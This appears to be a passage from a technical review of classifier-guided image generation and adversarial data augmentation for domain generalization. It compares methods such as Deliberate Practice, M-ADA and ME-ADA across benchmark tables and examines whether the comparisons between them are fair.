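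Yeo and colleagues also compared one round of searching, generating and fine-tuning with eight rounds that used the same total number of prompts and images. The first of the eight rounds brought the largest improvement, and both approaches ended with about the same error, so they chose a single round.

### Steering images of rare classes

Instead of searching for a prompt, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, steer the denoising of each image. At intervals, the sampler moves the image in the direction

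$$\nabla_x \log p(x) + \gamma\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \omega\,\nabla_x\, \mathcal{C}(x, y, f)$$

The first term makes the image realistic, the second makes it look like class $y$, and the third makes it useful to the classifier $f$. The experiments used three measures of usefulness $\mathcal{C}$: the classifier's loss, the entropy of its prediction, and a hardness score that measures how far the image lies from its class average in the classifier's feature space. The sampler runs for 30 denoising steps and applies this feedback at every fifth step, using its current estimate of the finished image.

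The feedback comes from a classifier that has finished training on real photographs. The generator makes all the new images before a new classifier trains from scratch on the real and generated images, so the loop runs only once.

Their main dataset, ImageNet-LT, has 115,800 photographs in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 per class. They used 1.3 million generated images to even out the class sizes. To keep these images close to the real data, they also gave the generator the embedding of a random photograph from the class, with some entries randomly set to zero for variety. The table shows accuracy on validation images as these parts are added in turn.

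| What guides the generator | All classes (%) | Classes with under 20 photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 59.52 | 50.74 |
| Class name and photograph | 59.95 | 49.50 |
| The same, with entries zeroed | 60.16 | 54.79 |
| The same, plus loss | 62.19 | 54.78 |
| The same, plus hardness | 57.70 | 56.57 |
| The same, plus entropy | 65.70 | 57.70 |

Entropy feedback added 5.5 points over all classes and 2.9 on the rare ones. The rare classes gained 7 points in total over the first row, but 4 of those came from the photographs and the zeroing rather than the feedback. Adding the entropy term made the images more useful but less like real photographs, raising their FID from 13.6 to 21.4.

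On NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of animals and objects in six settings, they balanced the groups with 229,000 generated images. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.0% without generated images, 32.7% with unguided ones and 49.2% with entropy feedback. The unguided baseline is described only in terms of text prompts, so real photographs may account for part of that gain. Raising the feedback strength $\omega$ from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered worst-group accuracy to 42.1%.

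### Generating more images when accuracy stalls

The same group later put the feedback inside the training run with Deliberate Practice, a method described in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025). The classifier trains only on generated images. Whenever its accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving for a set number of checks, the generator makes another batch, steered towards images for which the current classifier's predictions have high entropy. The new images stay in the dataset, as in the scheme of Volpi and colleagues.

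Steering avoids the need to generate a huge pool of images and keep only those the classifier is most uncertain about. The sampler favours such images by adding a gradient to each denoising step, as in the method of Dai and colleagues, but here it is the gradient of the entropy. The result is approximate because the sampler has to estimate entropy from a blurry, half-finished image. A steered image took 1.82 times as long to make as an ordinary one, but reaching similar accuracy by discarding images took about five times as much computation. With either approach, accuracy fell when the selection became too extreme, probably because the most uncertain images include harmful outliers.

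They support the idea with a theory of a linear classifier that trains only on points near a decision boundary. The classifier learns more per example from such points, up to a limit, as long as the boundary used to choose them stays close to the classifier's own. Because training moves the classifier's boundary, the choice of points has to be updated as training proceeds.

The experiments on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, used 50,000 training steps for every dataset size. The totals for steered generation include an initial set of ordinary images.

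| Images with steering | Accuracy (%) | Images without steering | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 62.68 | 130,000 | 59.44 |
| 416,000 | 66.92 | 400,000 | 61.92 |
| 3,138,000 | 68.88 | 4,000,000 | 62.32 |

In a separate test with the same schedule and final size, steering raised accuracy from 61.58% to 68.04%. Adding unsteered images in stages did no better than generating them all in advance, so the gain comes from the steering, not the timing.

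Further rounds seem to add much less than the first. On the full 1,000 classes, training on 654,000 ordinary images plus one steered batch of the same size gave 50.2% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for 1.3 million ordinary images. Eighteen more batches, for a total of 13 million images, raised accuracy only to 51.2%. This is consistent with Yeo and colleagues' results for one and eight rounds.

However, the classifier's weaknesses change during training. Early steered images of school buses had unusual colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. The classifier had also made fewer errors at earlier stages on the images that it got wrong when they joined the dataset. A run that used one early classifier to steer every later batch would show whether keeping the feedback current improves final accuracy.

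### Steering towards stable predictions

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, steer a diffusion model with almost the opposite aim. They work with tables of industrial measurements, such as readings from gas sensors that age over 36 months. An encoder first compresses each row to 16 numbers. While training it, they group the rows, for example by operating condition, and penalise differences in average loss between groups. This should favour patterns that hold in every group.

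The diffusion model then generates new codes, guided by a reward that rises when a predictor trained in this way agrees with the requested label. The reward also favours sparse regions and realistic rows. A generated row that the predictor gets wrong therefore receives a lower reward, whereas the search for adversarial prompts rewards such errors. After generation, the method clusters the data and gives less weight to clusters with high losses or many similar rows.

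Each generator produced as many rows as the training set contained. With the same weighting method, accuracy on later gas-sensor batches was 66.2% without generated rows, 67.2% with rows from TabDDPM, an unguided diffusion model, and 69.1% with rows from the guided model. On truck failures, the corresponding figures were 91.5%, 92.2% and 92.6%. TabDDPM works on the original columns and the guided model works on codes, so the two differ in more than guidance.

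The regression results are harder to trust. For aircraft engines, the squared error was 1.2% lower with the full method than with the baseline, while $R^2$, the share of variation explained, rose from 0.82 to 0.87. On a fixed test set, that rise in $R^2$ would require the squared error to fall by about 28%.

Rewarding agreement makes wrong labels less likely, but it also favours examples that the predictor already gets right. Such examples can still help where real data are scarce. The method has not been tested on images, so its results don't show whether rewarding agreement or seeking errors is better for an image classifier.

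### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

| Method | Feedback | What the method changes | Rounds | Generated data added | Gain over the same amount of unguided data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defuse | Wrong predictions | Latent codes, at random | 1 | 256 images per region | Not measured |
| Guided adversarial prompts | Loss or entropy, plus target domain | Prompt embeddings | 1 | 2,224 images | 11.0 points, iWildCam |
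| Feedback-guided synthesis | Entropy | Denoising steps | 1 | 1.3 million images | 5.5 points, ImageNet-LT |
| Deliberate Practice | Entropy of current classifier | Denoising steps | 1 to 47 | 48,000 to 12 million images | 6.5 points, ImageNet-100 |
| Invariant-guided diffusion | Agreement with a stable predictor | Denoising steps, in latent space | 1 | As many rows as the training set | 1.9 points, gas sensors |

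Methods that generate the same number of images can require different amounts of computation. In feedback-guided synthesis, generating a guided image took 21.9 seconds on one graphics card and an ordinary one 3.8, so the time for 1.3 million guided images would have produced about 7.5 million ordinary ones. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues point out that their method beat Fill-Up, which doesn't use classifier feedback, by 64.7% to 63.7% with half as many images. But if Fill-Up's 2.6 million images each took 3.8 seconds, Fill-Up needed only about a third of the generation time, not counting prompt preparation.

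Comparing feedback-guided generation with training on real photographs alone can overstate the benefit of feedback, because the text-to-image model also adds knowledge from the enormous image collection it was trained on. A classifier trained only on real photographs scored 37.1% on sketches of the ImageNet-100 classes and 60.8% on a collection of art, cartoons and other renditions. An earlier classifier trained on 130,000 unguided generated images scored 41.8% and 64.2%, although it was far worse on ordinary photographs. Deliberate Practice scored 52.0% and 76.6%, about 15 points above the classifier trained on real photographs, but 3 to 5 of those points had already been gained with generated images and no feedback.

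The two effects are easier to separate in the runs that Askari-Hemmat and colleagues made with one generator and one training schedule. With 3 to 4 million images, steering raised accuracy from 36.4% to 45.8% on sketches and from 60.9% to 71.3% on the other renditions. Feedback clearly helps here, but it is limited to what the generator has already learned to draw.

A stricter control would train the baseline on real images from the generator's training data, matched by class and number. If those worked equally well, generating images would take more computation than retrieving existing ones without improving accuracy. The choice of generator also matters. Among four versions of the model behind Stable Diffusion, an older one gave 59.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100, while the newer XL version gave only 52.8%. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to less varied images.

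Comparisons also need to control for information about the test domain. The iWildCam search used 256 unlabelled photographs from the test locations, which makes the task domain adaptation rather than single domain generalization. A fair baseline would use the same photographs, for example through ALIA's captions. Deliberate Practice doesn't aim at a test domain, but it uses labelled real photographs (50,000 for the full ImageNet) to decide when to generate more images. Its classifier was about as accurate on 1.3 million other real photographs, so it hadn't overfitted to those 50,000.

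### A budget from the reported counts

Classifiers trained only on generated images reached 62.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100 with 2 million unsteered images. Deliberate Practice reached 62.7% with 128,000 images, made up of 32,000 unsteered ones and six steered batches of 16,000. Each steered image takes 1.82 times as long to generate, so the whole set takes as long as about 207,000 unsteered images. At 3.8 seconds per unsteered image, that is 9 days on one graphics card, compared with 88 days for the 2 million.

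A set of 260,000 unsteered images takes slightly longer to generate than the steered set and gave 60.0%, so steering adds about 2.7 points for roughly the same generation time. That advantage depends heavily on how long steered images take to generate. At the 5.7-fold generation time of feedback-guided synthesis, the 128,000 images would take as long as about 580,000 unsteered ones. Unsteered sets of 400,000 and 2 million images gave 61.9% and 62.2%, so the advantage would shrink to less than one point.

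Searching for prompts takes time up front instead of for each image. Each of the 32 depth-estimation searches took about half an hour, or about 16 hours in total, and the 80,000 images then took no longer to generate than ordinary ones. Averaged over the images, the search adds about 0.7 seconds each, but all the images share 32 prompts.

Labelling images can cost more than generating them. Collecting five votes on each of the 96,000 steered images would take 480,000 judgements, while checking 20 images per class in each of the six batches would take 60,000. Defuse needed only 50 votes per cluster. It used 950 votes for the 19 MNIST regions, plus those for the clusters it rejected, and obtained 4,864 labelled training images. That saving depends on failures clustering in a 10-dimensional latent space, and they may cluster less neatly in the much larger latent space of a diffusion model.

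## Measuring the effect on unseen domains

Adaptive augmentation should make a classifier better on images unlike its training data, so researchers judge it by accuracy on domains not used in training. M-ADA, ME-ADA and the scheme of Volpi and colleagues improve this accuracy on most benchmarks, but not all. All three change pixels, so their results are not direct evidence about latent-space search. The gain also depends on the baseline, whose accuracy differs between papers by more than some of the reported gains.

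### Running the test

For digits, a researcher trains a small network on 10,000 MNIST images, once in the ordinary way and once with the augmentation scheme. Both classifiers then label the test images of SVHN, MNIST-M, SYN and USPS, and researchers usually report the average of the four accuracies. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* still used this test in 2026. The comparison is fair only if both classifiers use the same network. *Bi-Level Optimization* uses LeNet, while *Dealing with the Evil Twins* uses a plain three-layer network, so you can't tell from their digit scores which method is better.

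Results also vary from run to run. Over ten runs in the ME-ADA paper, accuracy on SVHN averaged 31.95% with ordinary training and 35.70% with the Volpi scheme, with a standard deviation of about 2 points for each. If the two methods were equally good, single runs of each would typically differ by about 2.8 points, but averages of ten runs would typically differ by about 0.9 points. The observed gap of 3.75 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

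Pretraining makes it harder to say which domains are unseen. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on many photographs. If the source domain were sketches, the classifier would have been trained on two domains, and photographs would not be unseen. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) therefore use only photographs as the source for such networks in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*.

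### Choosing settings without the targets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete until it includes a way to choose its settings. They worked with several training domains and compared three ways of choosing:

- accuracy on held-out images from the training domains
- accuracy on each training domain in turn, after training on the others
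- accuracy on the test domain itself, which they call oracle selection

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" does not accept oracle selection as a valid benchmark, because it needs data from the test domain that a real user wouldn't have. The paper limits oracle selection to 20 hyperparameter settings per algorithm and asks researchers who use it to say so.

How settings are chosen can change which method scores higher. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour is related to its label, but the relationship differs between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that let the same final layer work best in every training domain. When they chose settings on held-out training images, ordinary training scored 52.0% and invariant risk minimisation 51.8%. With oracle selection, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%.

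Researchers with only one source domain can't leave out a second one for validation. Efthymiadis and colleagues instead built a validation set by altering held-out source images with 76 standard transformations, sorted into ten groups. The set contains ten versions of each image, each altered by a random transformation from a different group.

The researchers then compared several published methods and their own. Accuracy on unaltered source images had a weak negative correlation with accuracy on unseen domains, so choosing a method by this accuracy would have favoured ordinary training. Choosing by accuracy on the altered images instead led to a method that was 22.2 points more accurate on the unseen domains of PACS. On Mini-DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, the improvement was 7.3 points.

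A method that trains on some of the transformations used for validation gets an inflated validation score. To prevent this, Efthymiadis and colleagues train with half of the transformation groups, validate with the other half, and then swap the halves. Noisy validation images would probably also inflate the score of a pixel search that mostly adds fine noise, so a team testing one should check how much of its score comes from the noise group.

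### Results on digits

The M-ADA and ME-ADA papers both include the Volpi scheme, so their figures can be compared. The table gives accuracy in percent for classifiers trained on 10,000 MNIST digits.

| Paper | Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-ADA | Ordinary | 27.83 | 52.72 | 39.65 | 76.94 | 49.29 |
| M-ADA | Volpi scheme | 35.51 | 60.41 | 45.32 | 77.26 | 54.62 |
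| M-ADA | M-ADA | 42.55 | 67.94 | 48.95 | 78.53 | 59.49 |
| ME-ADA | Ordinary | 31.95 | 55.96 | 43.85 | 79.92 | 52.9 |
| ME-ADA | Volpi scheme | 35.70 | 58.65 | 47.18 | 80.40 | 55.5 |
| ME-ADA | ME-ADA | 42.00 | 63.98 | 49.80 | 79.10 | 58.7 |

Both papers describe similar small networks with the same learning rate and batch size, yet their baselines differ by 3.6 points. The Volpi scheme therefore seems to gain 5.3 points in one paper and 2.6 in the other, although its accuracy differs by less than a point. M-ADA gains 10.2 points and ME-ADA 5.8, but their final accuracies are only 0.8 points apart. M-ADA's figure may also be slightly too high, because Qiao and colleagues appear to have chosen its settings on the same test collections.

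Copying results between papers can hide the problem. Chen, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues list ordinary training at 49.29%, the figure from the M-ADA paper, and ME-ADA at 59.32%, which the ME-ADA paper reports for its Bayesian version. The apparent gain is 10 points, but the Bayesian version gained 6.4 points over the baseline in the ME-ADA paper.

In Volpi and colleagues' other comparisons on the digits, measuring distance in feature space gave better accuracy on unseen collections than measuring it in pixels. Their scheme beat dropout, which switches off random units during training, on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN. Combining the scheme with ridge regularisation gave roughly the sum of the two improvements. Their ensemble of classifiers with different penalties adds little for its size. Qiao and colleagues list it at 55.8%, about 1.2 points above their figure for a single classifier.

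Classifiers trained with any of these schemes still make many errors. With M-ADA, the classifier misclassifies 57% of the house numbers in SVHN, while one trained on SVHN itself gets about 2% wrong. Simpler augmentation also does much better on this benchmark. Random convolutions alone reach an average accuracy of 74.56% without searching for the classifier's errors.

The method of Efthymiadis and colleagues reaches 82.61%, also without an adversarial search. It trains the classifier on images with standard transformations and on maps of their edges, then combines the classifier's predictions for each image and its edge map. The researchers chose the method's settings automatically on the altered validation images, so the score doesn't depend on tuning to the four test collections.

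### Why USPS hardly improves

On USPS, the Volpi scheme gains 0.3 points over ordinary training in the M-ADA paper and 0.5 in the ME-ADA paper, both small enough to be chance. Volpi and colleagues found a drop in their own experiments. M-ADA gains 1.6 points over ordinary training, and ME-ADA loses 0.8.

Their explanation, that training for a distant worst case does little for a collection so similar to MNIST, may account for part of the result, but there was still room to improve on USPS. Ordinary training gets 20% to 23% of its digits wrong. d-SNE, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, reaches 93.16% accuracy, and the edge-map method reaches 98.68%.

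So USPS differs from MNIST in ways that training can address but the pixel searches mostly miss. Digit size is a likely one, since scaling was the most useful transformation for USPS in *AdvST*. Testing on one collection isn't enough, since d-SNE gains 16 points on USPS but loses 1.6 points on SVHN.

### Synthetic corruption

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a change of domain synthetic if it was made by modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. By this definition, the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C are synthetic, as is MNIST-M, which places MNIST digits on new backgrounds. The house numbers of SVHN are natural.

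The adversarial schemes do comparatively well on synthetic corruption. The ME-ADA paper tested four kinds of network on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. It includes Mixup, which blends pairs of images, as a simple method for comparison.

| Training | AllConvNet | DenseNet | WideResNet | ResNeXt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
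| Ordinary | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 71.0 |
| Mixup | 75.4 | 75.4 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| Volpi scheme | 73.0 | 69.8 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ME-ADA | 78.2 | 76.9 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 80.5 |

Mixup does better than the Volpi scheme on average, mainly because the Volpi scheme adds only half a point on DenseNet. The Volpi scheme does better than Mixup on WideResNet and ResNeXt, and ME-ADA does better than Mixup on all four networks. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the averages were 44.4% for ordinary training, 47.4% for Mixup, 48.6% for the Volpi scheme and 52.3% for ME-ADA.

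M-ADA helps most when the corruption is most severe. Qiao and colleagues report that, compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points at the lowest severity (from 87.8% to 90.5%) and by 9.5 points at the highest (from 56.1% to 65.6%). The Volpi scheme gained 0.5 and 2.2 points at the same severities.

They also report the mean corruption error, which divides a classifier's error on each corruption by the error after ordinary training and averages the ratios. For example, M-ADA cut the error from 64.6% to 39.4% on shot noise, a ratio of 0.61, and from 34.1% to 30.6% on fog, a ratio of 0.90. Over all 19 corruptions, the mean was 0.82 for M-ADA and 0.97 for the Volpi scheme. As with ME-ADA, the pixel search seems to prepare a classifier better for noise than for fog.

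MNIST-C applies 16 corruptions to MNIST digits. Chen, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues list accuracies on it of 88.2% for ordinary training, 91.62% for random convolutions, 92.58% for the Volpi scheme and 94.53% for ME-ADA. ME-ADA is about 3 points ahead of random convolutions on these corrupted digits but about 15 points behind on the four other digit collections, so a team that tested only on corruptions would choose the wrong method for those collections.

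At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the same comparison gives 54.08% for ordinary training and 61.58% for the Volpi scheme. Replacing the usual normalisation layers with adaptive ones raises these figures to 72.9% and 78.4%. The adaptive layers bring a much larger gain than the adversarial examples, but the examples still add 5.5 points with these layers in place.

### Street scenes and pictures in different styles

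Volpi and colleagues used computer-generated street scenes from SYNTHIA, which shows three locations in different seasons, weather and light. They scored the pixel labelling by mean intersection over union. For each class, this metric divides the number of pixels that the network correctly labels as that class by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to it, then averages the results over classes.

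Qiao and colleagues trained on 900 highway images in one condition at a time and tested on two other locations in five conditions each.

| Training images | Ordinary (%) | Volpi scheme (%) | M-ADA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway at dawn | 18.70 | 19.66 | 22.33 |
| Highway in fog | 27.16 | 28.53 | 29.00 |
| Highway in spring | 35.02 | 36.85 | 37.47 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the network still scores very low in some cases that the averages don't show. After ordinary training on dawn images, the network scored 52.78% in the European town at dawn, but 0.93% in the New York-like city at night. M-ADA raised the night score to only 4.75%. M-ADA can also lower the score. After training in fog, it scored 32.00% in the foggy New York-like city, compared with 34.80% for ordinary training.

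Volpi and colleagues saw their clearest gains after training on night images, where their scheme always beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin. They suggest that ordinary training biases the network toward dark scenes, and that the altered images correct this bias. The table has no night sources, so it may understate the Volpi scheme's benefit.

The ME-ADA experiments on PACS used three of the four styles for training and the fourth for testing, so they are not single-source tests. Average accuracy was 68.7% with ordinary training, 69.9% with the Volpi scheme and 72.2% with ME-ADA. The largest gain was on sketches, where accuracy rose from 56.6% with ordinary training to 60.4% with the Volpi scheme and 63.0% with ME-ADA. On photographs, accuracy fell by 3.4 points with the Volpi scheme and rose by 0.1 points with ME-ADA.

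### The case for ordinary training

Those PACS results used AlexNet, a network from 2012. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7% on PACS using the larger ResNet-50 with ordinary training. That is 13.5 points higher than the AlexNet result, and almost four times ME-ADA's gain over its own baseline, so it is misleading to judge a new method by its results on an old network.

The main DomainBed experiment covered nine algorithms and seven datasets. It used 20 random settings for every combination of algorithm and test domain, and the whole study was repeated three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. When settings were chosen on held-out training images, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best of the eight special methods averaged 67.2%. Under all three ways of choosing settings, no method beat ordinary training by more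 than one point on average.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" suggests that ordinary training did so well because of the larger network, strong standard augmentation, careful tuning and, for rotated digits, more training data. It also notes that other methods might improve with the same treatment. The result was an important correction in 2020, but it doesn't settle the question for adaptive augmentation, because the paper's benchmark, DomainBed, gives each method several training domains, and the nine algorithms tested did not include the schemes of Volpi and colleagues, M-ADA or ME-ADA.

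The differences are often much larger in single-source tests than in tests with several training domains. The edge-map method beats ordinary training by about 30 points on the digits, with the same kind of small network and no tuning on the test collections. The differences may be smaller with several training domains partly because those domains already provide much of the variety that augmentation would otherwise have to supply.

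When models are trained on several source domains, the gap between ordinary training and specialized methods has remained small. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists PACS accuracies of 85.5% for ordinary training, 86.2% for CORAL, which matches feature statistics across domains, and 86.5% for a method from 2025. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, ordinary training scores 77.5% and the 2025 method scores 79.4%.

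A stronger baseline can also overturn a claimed record. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a method that trains with a learned model of how images change between domains. It reports 85.6% accuracy on PACS as the best known result, nearly 2 points above its best baseline, but ordinary training had already reached 85.7% in DomainBed. The two comparisons may have used different methods to choose settings, which can affect the score. Ordinary training in DomainBed scored only 83.3% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by leaving out one training domain at a time.

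Ordinary training has also improved. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) tested a stronger version, ERM++, on data with some wrong labels. ERM++ scored 82.4% on PACS, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training. Adversarial augmentation is likely to produce wrong labels, so ERM++ would be a useful baseline for it.

### From synthetic changes to natural ones

Taori and colleagues raised another objection in 2020. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to natural ones. Because more accurate classifiers usually do better on every test, the researchers first separated robustness from ordinary accuracy. Suppose one classifier falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new test, but it loses 14 points,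 compared with 5 for the first.

Their measure, effective robustness, is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new test that one would expect from an ordinarily trained classifier with the same standard accuracy. A classifier can have high effective robustness and still be worse than before on both tests. They therefore also report relative robustness, the plain change in accuracy on the new test compared with the same network without the special training.

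The study's main natural test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs meant to reproduce the ImageNet test set. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of $-0.05$ with robustness to pixel attacks and only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions, and the latter accounts for about 6% of the variation. The only approach that helped on several natural tests was training on larger and more varied datasets, and it didn't always work. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

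The two measures gave opposite results for classifiers trained on pixel attacks and tested on video frames. On one dataset, their effective robustness to small changes between frames averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged $-8.5$. They lost less accuracy between frames than expected from their starting accuracy, but they started so much lower that, on average, they ended up less accurate than the same networks without this training.

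The exceptions include results on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, a change more like that in PACS. One classifier trained on pixel attacks had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7. A combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, had an effective robustness of 11.2. Taori and colleagues tested no ImageNet classifiers trained by distributionally robust optimisation, the approach behind the Volpi scheme. Their results don't test these schemes directly, but they are a good reason to doubt that gains on CIFAR-10-C will carry over to new photographs.

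Efthymiadis and colleagues provide newer evidence from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours. They trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from two others.

| Training | Accuracy at the two new hospitals (%) |
|---|---|
| AugMax | 82.56 |
| AdvBNN | 84.04 |
| Ordinary | 86.42 |
| Random convolutions | 87.70 |
| Adversarial Bayesian augmentation | 89.88 |
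| Standard transformations and edge maps | 94.37 |

AugMax searches for the most damaging mixture of standard transformations, and AdvBNN trains a Bayesian network on pixel attacks. Both did worse than ordinary training. Cheng, Gokhale and Yang's adversarial Bayesian augmentation, which searches over the weights of random filters, gained 3.5 points. So an adversarial search can help with a natural change, but its success seems to depend heavily on how it changes the image.

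The best method did not search for errors, and its effectiveness varied across datasets. On NICO++, where the test images show objects in settings absent from training, it raised accuracy only from 23.8% to 27.3%.

### Large pretrained models

The strongest results on PACS now come from models pretrained on huge image collections. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the features of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, the last two of which were pretrained on unlabeled images. A method that adds information about the domain reached average accuracies from about 89% to 98.6%, depending on the model. For the largest models, this method was little or no better than ordinary training.

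These collections probably contain many cartoons and sketches, so PACS no longer tests such a model on unseen kinds of images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) tries to separate the two effects by dividing test images according to how well they fit what the model learned in pretraining. Special training methods do very well on images that fit and poorly on those that don't. They still beat ordinary training by up to 10% on the latter, so they may help more on those images than the averages on standard benchmarks suggest.

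A pretrained generator can also supply the missing domains. In *PAPT++*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) search Stable Diffusion for images with a high loss under the current classifier. They adjust a small set of weights added to the generator, rather than latent codes, and keep the search close to 32 reference images per class. Each of eight rounds produces 16 new training images per class. They repeated each PACS, VLCS and Office-Home experiment three times, and did not use the test domains to choose settings in any experiment.

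The table compares average accuracy on unseen domains. PAPT, an earlier method by the same authors, generates varied images without feedback from the classifier. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs.

| Test | Network | Ordinary (%) | PAPT (%) | PAPT++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 49.34 | 72.72 | 73.43 |
| PACS | ResNet-50 | 66.90 | 76.84 | 79.37 |
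| VLCS | ResNet-18 | 59.56 | 73.37 | 74.21 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-50 | 54.50 | 62.03 | 65.36 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 | 68.90 | 74.11 | 82.34 |

On the first four tests, most of the improvement over ordinary training did not require classifier feedback. The newer method added another 0.7 to 3.3 points, but not all of that gain comes from searching for errors, because the method also changed other parts of the procedure.

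PAPT++ raised ResNet-18's accuracy on the other PACS styles from 34.15% to 82.18% with sketches as the source. Much of this gain presumably comes from Stable Diffusion's knowledge of photographs and paintings. With photographs as the source, the setting that Efthymiadis and colleagues accept for pretrained networks, PAPT++ scored 61.08%, slightly below PAPT's 62.12%. With paintings as the source, it scored 70.01%, while UDIM, which doesn't use a text-to-image model, scored 80.49%.

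Feedback appears to help most on CIFAR-10-C, where PAPT++ gained 8.2 points over PAPT. Each round adds only 160 generated images to the 50,000 real ones. If the training loss averages each group separately, one generated image has about 300 times the influence of a real one. This could help explain why accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, compared with about half a point for ordinary training. At the highest severity, PAPT++ was only 2 points ahead of the next-best method, so that lead could be due to chance.

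### Results from latent codes

There are fewer results on new domains for searches that actually change latent codes, and the tests differ from those above. Poursaeed and colleagues' StyleGAN search gained 0.6 points on photographs from a new source. Gowal and colleagues' search clearly beat random codes only when the test colours were very rare in the generator's training data. DMAT improved results under new kinds of attack, which are synthetic changes.

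Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between searching latent codes and attacking pixels. With the detectors of AI-generated images that they trained, latent search was about 11 points ahead of pixel attacks. But their search could never make a label wrong, an advantage it would not have with an object classifier.

*ED-SAM* (2024) comes closer to a latent version of the Volpi scheme. It moves the latent code of a diffusion model to make adversarial training images for CLIP, on the grounds that codes from a normal distribution are easier to control than pixels. But training CLIP on a large set of images and captions is very different from training a classifier to recognize ten digits from one small dataset.

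*Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* argues that generative methods take a lot of computation and often produce images without enough quality or variety, so a classifier can overfit to them. To test whether searching latent codes justifies the extra computation, an experiment could run the pixel and latent searches from the same 10,000 MNIST digits for the same number of rounds, then test both classifiers on the same four collections. The generator would have to be trained on those 10,000 digits alone, because training it on coloured digits would give the latent search information that the pixel search lacks.
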